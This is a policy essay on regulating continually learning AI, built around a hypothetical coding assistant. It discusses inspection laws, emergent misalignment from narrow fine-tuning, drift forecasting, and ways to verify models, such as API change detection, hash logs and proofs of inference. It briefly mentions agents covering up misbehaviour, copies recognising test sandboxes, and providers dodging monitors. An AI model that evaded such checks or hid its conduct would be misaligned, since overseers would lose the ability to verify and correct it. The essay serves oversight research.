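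The new forecast makes the technology even harder to predict, which strengthens the argument against fixing rules now. But it also leaves less time to legislate later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the main high-risk rules will first apply in December 2027. If a legislature began in 2028 and took as long, its rules would first apply in 2034, well after Patel expects AI to match every expert. California moved much faster with SB 53, which took effect about a year after it was introduced.

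Some of Patel's guests would find even a year too long. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is less worried and thinks it is too early to pause. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

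### Whether a frozen system is safer

Another argument for restraint is that limits on learning can themselves do harm, as when a frozen medical model loses accuracy because its patients have changed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, extend this argument to systems trained by reward. They argue that a fixed "policy", the rule a system uses to choose its actions, gets worse until a person retrains it. This happens because the system's own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions shift, its owners revise their goals, and situations arise that training never included. They regard both the decline and the retraining as safety risks, so they deny that a fixed policy is the safer option.

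Behdin and colleagues discuss the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a matching algorithm that keeps learning from the results of its matches. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the options for the next one. Lyft's drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. The other cases are Cursor's Tab model and robots that learn in simulation and then often fail with real friction and worn joints. The researchers also simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint. As friction built up, the fixed policy failed, while the one that kept learning maintained its performance.

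This is decent evidence that learning systems perform better at narrow jobs with a measurable reward, but not that they are safer, because the cases measure things like revenue, pickup times and accepted suggestions. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose reward signal is available after release and trustworthy. They count the acceptance rate of suggestions as reliable feedback. That may be roughly right for the quality of CodeBot's code, but it is wrong for its refusals, since a user who wants malware will reward it for complying. Their argument supports letting CodeBot learn a new programming library from its users, but not letting users' reactions decide what it refuses.

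A provider that forgoes continual learning can still retrain its system periodically. Behdin and colleagues compare the two approaches. Under periodic retraining, performance falls between updates and jumps back after each one. If CodeBot's provider could release new weights every week, the falls would be small. Behdin and colleagues also recommend monitoring safety constraints while a system learns, and keeping a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves. Lyft's engineers, who wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", alternated between policies in live service to compare them before the global rollout.

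### What each argument rules out

People who favour waiting tend to argue that the technology is too uncertain to regulate, that release is the wrong trigger, and that limits on learning cause harm. These claims have different consequences for a drafter.

Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed definitions and limits. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rather apply existing laws sector by sector, and asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a company that used a coding agent to improve its training pipeline. A legislature that can't answer that question shouldn't pass the ban. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how rules can become outdated. Governments had based some rules on the expectation that companies would keep scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but early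 in 2025 there were signs that this was ending. SB 53, passed later that year, also counts the later stages of training, though it still uses computing power as the measure. Some duties would be useful however the technology developed, such as keeping a working copy of the version that evaluators tested.

Some people who want more regulation agree with Patel about the release gate, including Barez in the article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If release is the wrong trigger, a legislature can choose another, such as the fixed schedule Patel suggests. A provider can't avoid a quarterly inspection by describing each nightly update as insignificant. Inspections are also a duty, and they require legislation unless companies let inspectors in voluntarily.

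Limits on learning could cause harm, which is a reason to be careful with freezes and long intervals between updates. This concern applies little to inspections, which let the system keep learning unless an inspector finds a problem. A legislator could therefore accept most of what Patel says about the technology and still vote for a short inspection law this year.

### The cost of waiting

Patel's other predictions in the August essay are among the better arguments against delay. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's. Patel expects that once an assistant has spent months learning a customer's business, changing supplier will be like firing an experienced employee and training a replacement. Providers may subsidise customers who let models learn from their work, and refuse their best models to those who don't. The company with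 the best model would attract more demanding work, learn more from it and move further ahead.

Companies would also have reason to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel argues that if models learned mainly from use, a gap like that would give a competitor four months of extra experience. Companies would therefore have less time to assess new models, even though learning would make those models harder to assess.

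Suppose a legislature waits three years and then requires providers to record the source of every stored memory. By then CodeBot might have 50,000 customers, with years of notes whose sources nobody recorded and the provider could not reconstruct. Legislators would have to exempt the old notes or make customers give them up, and customers who depended on CodeBot would lobby for the exemption. The EU has similarly exempted most high-risk systems that are on the market before its rules apply.

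Delaying some duties does much less harm than delaying others. A legislature can tighten a 2% limit later, but nobody can recreate a baseline that the provider deleted in 2027. Wilf-Townsend's advice in Lawfare, which is more modest than Patel's, is that legislators should consider the possibility of learning systems when they assess today's proposals.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that in November California unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs, and that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. They call it defeatist and premature to give up on policy because AI is moving fast.

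### Quarterly inspections in American mines

American law already requires regular inspections of a workplace that changes every day. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, inspectors must examine every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year, without advance notice. Because digging changes a mine with every shift, Congress also required a certified person chosen by the operator to check underground coal mines for gas and other hazards before each shift. Mines that give off more than a million cubic feet of explosive gas a day also get a spot inspection every five working days. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of the affected area at once.

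An AI inspection law could copy this arrangement, with frequent tests by the provider, extra visits to the riskiest systems and a power to stop the learning. But inspecting an AI company may take longer than inspecting a mine. Patel says that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months embedded at Anthropic before reporting on how much AI had sped up its research. At that depth, four inspections a year would keep inspectors there all year. Much can also change at these companies within a quarter. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the beginning of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

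### Laws that are easier to correct

A legislature that fears getting the details wrong can let officials update technical rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls by default into the category with the strictest duties. The Commission can change that figure itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. This power suits a number that goes out of date, but replacing duties on models with duties on deployments would need a new law.

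An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but the law may lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks, expired at the end of September 2025 as the government was shutting down. Congress took about six weeks to revive it, even though many of the companies it covered wanted it renewed. A safety duty that companies disliked would have fewer defenders, and the companies could end it just by delaying a vote.

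A scheduled review is a milder option. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the Act's definitions of frontier models and covered developers. The law stays in force during the review, but the department can only make recommendations, which the legislature may ignore. The review also doesn't cover "substantially modified", the term that matters most for CodeBot.

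For a learning system, the updating power is probably the most useful of these, because tests will need to change more often than a legislature can amend the law. The power needs a limit, such as a legislative veto, since officials could otherwise loosen the rules as easily as tighten them.

### A specimen clause for CodeBot

This draft is again hypothetical:

> (1) The regulator must inspect every covered system at least once a quarter, without advance notice to the provider. It may inspect more often if a system changes quickly or an earlier visit found a problem. (2) The provider must keep working copies of the baseline and of the last version released each week, and must give the inspector any copy or customer's instance the inspector selects. (3) The inspector must compare the current version with the baseline on fresh material and look for dangerous abilities that no existing test covers.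 (4) If the inspector finds a significant rise in risk, the regulator may stop further learning from reaching customers until the provider corrects the cause. (5) Between visits, the provider must repeat the comparison every week with new questions and report any significant decline within two days. (6) The regulator may change the tests and the inspection interval by rule, unless the legislature objects within 90 days. It must report every year on whether the law still suits the systems in use. (7) Every paragraph except (2) expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

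Suppose an inspector tests CodeBot at release and again after 91 nights, when the provider has released 91 new versions. At the pace of Cursor's Tab model, the provider would have released between about 1,100 and 1,450. The share of harmful requests that CodeBot complies with has risen from 1% to 2.8%. If the inspector tests each of the two versions with 2,300 prompts, the chance of detecting the difference is about 99%. But if CodeBot receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, it has already complied with about 840 more than it would have at the original rate.

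An inspector who visited monthly would arrive when the rate was 1.6%, after only about 90 extra harmful answers. The inspector would need about 5,600 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller rise. The weekly tests in paragraph (5) would take less effort and would probably detect it by the fourth week if the provider ran them honestly.

Short-lived faults are harder to catch. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update four days after starting to release it, and a one-day visit each quarter would overlap with a fault like that about one time in 20. The weekly copies improve the odds, since a version in use for four days has a better than even chance of being the last one released that week. But they don't preserve the memories in customers' instances. A customer could join in the second week, fill its instance with false permissions, use it to attack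 other companies and cancel in the eleventh week, leaving no instance for the inspector to select.

Inspection has a clearer advantage over a change plan when CodeBot develops an ability that nobody listed, such as the skill at finding exploitable flaws in the earlier example. Paragraph (3) requires the inspector to look for such abilities, and the inspector can test for whatever other models have recently learned to do. The regulator could then add a test for the new ability under paragraph (6) without waiting for a new statute. However, CodeBot's customers might have had the ability for up to three months before anyone looked for it.

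## Can anyone bound what a learning system will become?

An inspector can measure how far CodeBot has changed without having predicted the change. A regulator that approves a change plan has a harder job, because it accepts versions that nobody has made yet. It needs some reason to believe that the plan's tests will keep the total change within a limit, and that a system which passes them hasn't changed for the worse in ways they don't measure. Statisticians have a fairly good basis for believing this about narrow medical software, but much of the evidence on general-purpose models is against it.

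### How small permitted losses add up

Suppose a diagnostic program is right 90% of the time, and the rule lets each update be up to one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. After twelve updates, accuracy could be 78%, even though every update passed. If the rule instead compares each update with the original, no version may fall below 89%, however many updates follow.

Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for software soon after the FDA first proposed change plans. A manufacturer keeps proposing new versions of a yes-or-no diagnostic test. An update is acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls more than five points below the reference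 version and at least one of them rises. The approval rules differ mainly in which version is the reference.

The table gives the specificity of the last approved version in two of the simulations. Sensitivity came out almost the same.

| Approval rule | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.2% |
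| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

When the proposals slowly got worse, comparing each one with the last approved version led to a loss of about seven points. Comparing with the original prevented nearly all of that loss, but it worked badly when the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. By then almost any proposal could beat the original, so the rule approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than versions already in use.

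Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the law requires. The final version was still five points better than the original, so it would easily have met a duty to stay as good as the assessed version. But a patient who had been using the best version would consider the decline a failure. The specimen clauses for CodeBot have the same gap. If the provider cut compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 0.5%, the change plan would still let it rise towards 2%. A drafter could close the gap by adding a comparison with the best version released so far, which the provider could run from its snapshots.

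### Many tests, and tests used twice

A release gate that runs every night will probably pass a bad version sooner or later, as the example of the procedure licence showed.

Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals within a window of time, counting an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. That number can be no higher than the sum of the individual tests' error rates. Keeping it to 0.2 over fifteen rounds means that each test may wrongly pass a bad version at most about 1.3% of the time. They also tried a more generous measure, which divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of proven improvements, so a company whose product really improves is allowed more bad approvals.

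Nightly learning needs stricter tests than this, but they are still possible. To keep the expected number of errors at 0.2 over a year, each nightly test can have an error rate of at most about 1 in 1,800. By the usual sample-size formula, such a test needs a little under three times as much data as one with a 5% error rate.

The strict rules also delay good updates. In a simulation where the manufacturer retrained on a growing body of data, specificity averaged 85.8% over the whole period under the strict rules and 92.8% when every update was approved automatically. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their two strict rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that a fully automatic process may not be the answer. For example, experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic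 rule. This resembles CERRE's periodic check on cumulative change.

These results mostly assume that the patients stay the same. In a simulation where the relative merits of the versions kept shifting, the rule that compares each update with every approved version ended at 63.2%, while the untouched original would have scored 77.2%. The rule had approved updates that looked better when tested but were worse on average. CodeBot's users will certainly change as the product does, so drafters should probably worry about this simulation most.

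The guarantees also require new data for every test. Suppose a provider has twenty candidate versions, all exactly 90% accurate, and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. Luck alone typically moves a score by about one point. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the best of them will score around 91.8%, and the provider will think it has found an improvement. On new questions, that version would score about 90% again. If the provider builds next month's candidates from the winner and reuses the old questions, it will gradually fit the system to the test. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing only on data collected after a version has been proposed.

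### Certifying a whole region of weights

Under all of these rules, a version is tested after it has been made. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to prove beforehand that every permitted update will keep a model's accuracy at or above a chosen minimum on a task it has already learned.

The method gives each weight a range, such as 0.9 to 1.1 for a weight that is now 1.0. Together, the ranges form a box around the current model. The software then carries the ranges through the network. If the input is 2, the weight's contribution lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer starts from that range. This gives a worst case for each test example, and therefore a minimum accuracy on those examples for every model in the box. An optimiser enlarges the box as long as that minimum stays above the limit. The developer can then train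 the model in any way and on any data, provided the software moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge.

The main weakness of a procedure licence is that nobody knows what users will teach the system. The certificate would be very useful for such a licence because it holds regardless of what the system is taught.

It still depends on a sample of test examples, so the measured worst case must beat the limit by a margin of

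√(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

where *N* is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000.

The experiments used small models, or small parts of large ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network only for handwritten digits, and that network had two convolutional layers and one final layer. For photographs, they certified just the classifier at the end of a larger network. For text, they froze language models from companies such as OpenAI and Voyage and certified a single added layer that sorted text into hateful and harmless, or by sentiment, but not the weights of the language models themselves.

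The extra computing was modest at this size: learning two tasks involving digits took 43 seconds with the certificate and 16 without it. The main obstacle is scale, because the calculation treats worst cases in different parts of the network as if they could all happen together, so its bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up practically frozen.

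A box can also be safe but leave the system little room to learn. In the hardest digit test, accuracy on a second task was 20% inside an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free. A developer who wants both the guarantee and a useful amount of learning therefore needs some idea in advance of what the system will have to learn, a condition that also limits medical change plans.

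### A guarantee about the file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, offer a guarantee that does work on large language models, but it concerns the released file.

Companies often distribute models in a compressed form that rounds each weight to one of sixteen levels. If the nearby levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, anything between 0.15 and 0.25 is stored as 0.2. The method lets a model learn by moving each weight inside that interval:

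weight in use = stored weight + *M* × tanh(*u*)

Here *M* is a little less than the distance to the nearer edge of the interval, and training adjusts *u*. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training can't push the weight across the edge. Rounding the updated weights therefore gives exactly the file the company released. Liu and colleagues checked this on every weight they constrained, as many as 24 billion in one model. The only failures were single weights in two long runs.

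The guarantee covers the stored parameters, not the model's behaviour. In tests on published versions of two model families, the updated models learned between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts, so they behaved differently from the released ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the original model's validation does not carry over to the updated model. Over one full cycle of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. The researchers also took an update whose training had gone wrong and forced its weights back inside the intervals. Every weight then passed the check, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million, compared with about 11 for a working model.

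They also estimated behavioural drift from the width of the intervals and the model's sensitivity to each weight, but the estimate was too low by a factor of between 16 and 383. A statutory limit on how far the weights may move would therefore give little indication of how far behaviour may move.

The method would suit a rollback duty better, because the update is a separate file. The provider can remove it and be certain that the released model is restored. But an inspector who found that the released file matched the assessed one would be wrong to conclude that nothing had changed.

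### Narrow training with wide effects

A limit on how far measured behaviour may change avoids that mistake, but it assumes that a system whose tested behaviour has barely changed has barely changed in other ways. The best-known evidence against this assumption is "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones.

For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure after training was about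 50%. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example for teaching.

The models trained on flawed code still refused most openly harmful requests, which is a particular problem for the specimen clauses. If CodeBot changed in this way, its compliance rate might stay near 1% while it gave dangerous advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

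Later work has confirmed the effect but found it inconsistent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result by training GPT-4o on flawed code, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that the 20% figure came from eight questions picked for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

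Schreiber and Goldstein are optimistic about prevention. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, the model had learned at least 90% of its task beforehand, so the developer could have stopped training in time. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because the model they followed kept improving at its task after misalignment set in. Stopping early may not be an option for CodeBot, which trains every night, and Schreiber and Goldstein trace the problem to training that continues after the task is learned.

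The largest comparison so far is from November. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate before training and *r*′ the rate after. A rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another, with no clear link to size. (Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the 200-billion threshold for flawed code.) Part of the largest change may be lost ability, since that model also got worse at ordinary tests, and each combination was trained only once.

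Their most useful finding for a drafter is that models with the same overall score can behave differently. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on one of the mathematics datasets produced a rate of zero on those questions but a change of 0.31 in deception. The resulting model would have passed a legal limit on one overall misalignment score.

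Watching the weights during training doesn't solve this. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a single 14-billion-parameter model and found that sudden turns in its weights, which earlier researchers had linked to misalignment, did not reliably coincide with bad behaviour. They also found that a seemingly rapid cure was mostly due to the good examples being longer. Small accidents in the data can evidently change the result a lot.

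Most of these researchers used deliberately bad training data, while CodeBot's users are mostly ordinary programmers. But harmless data can have side effects too. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experience only from harmless tasks. Attacks on them soon succeeded more often, and no agent returned to its original level of safety. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) covers agents that rewrite their own prompts and memory while their weights stay frozen. The more readily these agents adapted to new tasks, the more they disrupted their earlier abilities.

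*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes a direct measure of drift with a legal-sounding "tolerance threshold". The method makes small changes to the model's weights in many directions and tests safety after each one, which takes too much computation to do throughout training. After one 7-billion-parameter model had trained on selected examples from an ordinary set of instructions, small changes to its weights were enough to make its safety collapse. Two versions of a model can therefore get similar safety scores today but differ greatly in how much more they can learn before becoming unsafe.

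### Why forecasts might fail

A learning system also influences what it learns next, because users react to its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this could make its future behaviour very hard to forecast.

One possible obstacle is that small differences can grow quickly, as they do in weather. Suppose two copies of CodeBot differ by 0.01 percentage points in some behaviour and the difference doubles every week. After ten weeks it would be about ten percentage points. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only a little over three weeks. Randomness in the system's answers doesn't remove the problem, since random systems can amplify small differences too.

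A system may also have several stable end states. One customer's CodeBot might store cautious notes, give cautious answers and attract routine work. Another's might store a few permissive notes, retrieve them often and attract riskier requests, which lead it to store more permissive notes. Each pattern would reinforce itself. If every trial before release settled into the cautious pattern, the evaluators would learn nothing about the permissive one.

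A single pair of diverging copies shows that a system is sensitive, and a single bad run shows that a bad end state exists, but no number of good runs rules either out. If 300 independent trials all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of runs would end badly. With 50,000 customers, that could still mean 500 bad instances, even if the trials matched real use perfectly. An attacker could also search for the rare inputs that lead to a bad end state.

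So far, this argument rests on analogies with physics and simple neural networks. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not measure either effect in a learning assistant, and they say it is an empirical question how common the obstacles are. They propose test sandboxes to answer it. For CodeBot, evaluators might run a thousand copies through months of simulated work, with scripted requests, simulated programmers who react to the answers, and some tasks that the copies choose themselves. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning, test each copy and record how it had changed. They would also have to watch for copies that might recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

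The records could then train a forecasting monitor. The monitor would use a copy's current state and upcoming work to estimate, for example, the chance that the copy's compliance rate will pass 2% within a month, and would warn when it could no longer make a reliable estimate. Some early evidence suggests that such forecasts are possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But that was one round of training on a known dataset, whereas CodeBot would go through hundreds of rounds on data that nobody has seen yet.

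Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose that developers choose learning rules that are easier to predict. Under a "contractive" rule, two copies that start out different become more alike when given the same experience, so small errors fade. Early experience presumably fades too, which is a drawback in an assistant that customers pay to remember things. A developer could also limit how long a system accumulates experience to the period over which its behaviour can be forecast. Sceptics reply that it may be impossible for a general-purpose learning system to avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the sceptics may be right and say that only experiments will settle the question.

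### What each design needs

The designs require quite different things of this evidence. In the table, a narrow system is one with a fixed task and answers that someone can check, such as a diagnostic program.

| Design | What it needs | Narrow system | General-purpose system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change plan | Tests that would show any important change | Largely available | Available only for listed behaviours |
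| EU rule on planned learning | A sound forecast of performance after learning | Plausible while the data stay similar | Not available |
| Procedure licence | A gate that keeps catching unsafe versions | Available, with fresh data | Uncertain, because new faults may escape it |
| Distance limit | A measure of distance that reflects behaviour | Available | No single measure is adequate |
| Rollback | A clean copy, and someone who notices the fault | Available | Available for faults that people notice |
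| Deployment duty | Limits enforced outside the model | Available | Available for actions, not for advice |
| Periodic inspection | A good measurement of the current system | Available | Partly available |

For narrow systems, the case for approving changes in advance is strong. The regulator can compare each version with the original and the best one so far, use fresh data, and budget for errors across the year. It should be more careful where the population is changing quickly, because the guarantees are weaker there. A mathematical certificate may be practical for a small model or a final layer.

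The EU rule is hardest to meet when the system is general. A provider that says it has "pre-determined" a system's future performance is making a forecast, and nobody has shown that they can forecast a general-purpose model's performance through months of open-ended learning. The high-risk uses in Annex III are mostly narrower. A recruitment tool that only ranks applicants could meet the requirement with documented limits for each group. The requirement would be much harder to meet for an agent that also writes to applicants and remembers what managers say about them.

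Change plans and distance limits require less, because a company only has to measure a change after it happens and before release. For CodeBot, the obvious improvement is to test many more behaviours. Suppose the weekly test covered fifty properties, including deception, bad advice and discrimination as well as compliance with harmful requests. Each property would need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms as rare as before, which raises the number of prompts per property from 2,300 to about 5,000, or 250,000 in all for each of the two versions. That is a small number for a company that answers hundreds of millions of requests a day. The test should include questions that seem harmless, since those exposed the models trained on flawed code.

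Even fifty tests wouldn't bound a behaviour that nobody had listed for testing. Duties to provide rollback and to limit what an instance may do depend least on prediction, so they matter more for more general systems. These duties would still limit some of the damage if a regulator were wrong about what CodeBot will become.

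## Which duties can be checked without the developer's word?

Each specimen clause for CodeBot depends on a measurement, such as a compliance rate or a count of stored notes, and the provider usually takes that measurement. A 2% limit achieves little if the provider can report 1.5% regardless of what its tests found.

The facts that matter differ in who can see them:

- Anyone with an account can see how the product answers, whether the model behind it has changed, and what the company has published.
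- An inspector with access can also see the weights, the stored copies, the feedback the system learned from, the test logs and the customers' memories.
- Only the developer knows whether those records are complete. It might have run a test four times and logged the fifth attempt, or released a version that appears in no log.

### Detecting a change through the interface

Companies often sell access to a model under a version name, which implies that the model stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested this by sending the single letter "x" and asking for a reply of one token. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gave to its likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over ten requests at each of two dates and calculate

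*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of different tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* on the earlier and later dates. They then shuffle the twenty replies into two random groups many times. If few shuffles give a value as large as *S*, the model has probably changed.

The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers checked 189 live services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers would not give details. The test needs log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. At the usual 5% significance level, hourly tests of an unchanged model would also raise about 438 false alarms a year, so a monitor has to use a stricter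 threshold.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens have equal scores. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model gives each token about half the time. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which only one of the two appears.

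An unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two tokens will give the same one three times in a row in a quarter of tests (2 × ½³), and ten times in a row in about one test in 500. The researchers therefore combine five prompts, with three replies to each. On nine small open models, a changed version scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best method that used only the text reached 61% at that cost. In a 23-day trial on 53 live services, 8 changed and stayed changed for at least four days. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

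Neither method shows whether a change was permitted. Both can flag new training, a new system prompt or a different graphics processor. They would flag CodeBot every morning, and the regulator would find out only that it had learned something.

These tests are better for checking a promise not to change the model. If the law requires seven days between releases, an outsider can detect new weights released too early. If a regulator suspends CodeBot's licence and allows only a frozen version, the same tests can show whether that version is frozen. They could also check a rollback to the version of the 21st night, if somebody found border inputs for that version while it was in service and recorded the replies. A dishonest provider might recognise the one-letter prompts and route them to a frozen copy, so a monitor should hide them among ordinary requests.

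Outsiders can also send harmful requests and count how many CodeBot answers. They can't test the baseline this way once the provider has withdrawn it, so they need results from release day for comparison. The provider may close their accounts for sending such requests, unless the law protects this kind of research.

### Fingerprints, logs and proofs

With the provider's cooperation, an inspector can check much more. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight in a hundred billion changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same hash. If CodeBot's provider files the baseline's hash on release day, an inspector who receives a copy three years later can quickly confirm that it is the original, which was only an assumption in the rollback example. But the hash doesn't show how the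 model behaves or which file customers were using.

A tamper-evident log uses hashes to protect records. Each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, record*ᵢ*)

The provider sends the latest hash from its log to the regulator every night. If the provider later rewrites the test result from the 40th night, every hash from that night on will differ from those the regulator holds. The regulator can therefore check that nobody changed a record afterwards, but the record may have been false from the start.

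The AI system may also be able to interfere with the log. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) says that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence, but argues that companies should secure their recording systems in case later agents try to subvert them. CodeBot writes some of its own notes, so it should not be able to edit the log of those notes.

Secure hardware can issue a signed statement of which software and model a chip has loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, explains that users must then trust the chip's maker, and that the chips offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Current versions are also unsuitable for large-scale training or for running models with several terabytes of weights.

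A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the weights. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model. By November the gap was much smaller. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes about 72 times the computing power of ordinary use per graphics processor, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

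Proving every reply would take too much computing, but a regulator needs proofs for only a random sample. If it picked one in 10,000 replies after they were sent, the proofs would add about 0.7% to the provider's computing. If the provider had used an unlisted model for 1% of its replies, 500 random checks would have a 99% chance of detecting the substitution.

FlashProve could also verify CodeBot's nightly safety test, if CodeBot were a model of similar size. The provider would first commit to the new weights, which takes about 39 minutes. At 110 tokens a second, proving 10,000 replies of about 1,000 tokens each would take one processor 26 hours, so four could finish overnight. The regulator could then mark the replies itself. The provider might still generate several replies to each question and submit the safest, so the rules would also have to specify how the model chooses its words.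 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

A checker with access to the weights can instead repeat some of the calculations, which takes less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity to its replies, which a checker can use to detect an unauthorised modification. This would suit an inspector on the provider's premises.

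For a procedure licence, the regulator would want a proof of training, showing that tonight's weights came from last night's weights, the logged feedback and the approved update rule. Such proofs are still a research goal. In the meantime, an inspector could pick a night, rerun the update from the snapshot and check whether the result matched. If the provider departed from its procedure on one night in ten, a dozen reruns a year would have about a 72% chance of catching it. The provider would have to make its training repeatable, since graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

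| Method | What it can show | Practical for the largest models in 2026? | Covers stored memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered a filed record | Yes | Yes |
| Secure hardware | Which software and model a chip loaded | No | Only if the store runs on the same hardware |
| Proof of a reply | These weights produced this reply | For samples, probably soon | No |
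| Proof of training | An update followed the approved procedure | No | No |

The gap for memory matters because CodeBot's notes reach the model as text in the prompt. A proof could show that the right weights answered that prompt, but not that the provider's software had retrieved the right notes. For that, a regulator would have to rely on the log of the notes and on tests of the whole instance.

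### What evaluators found with more access

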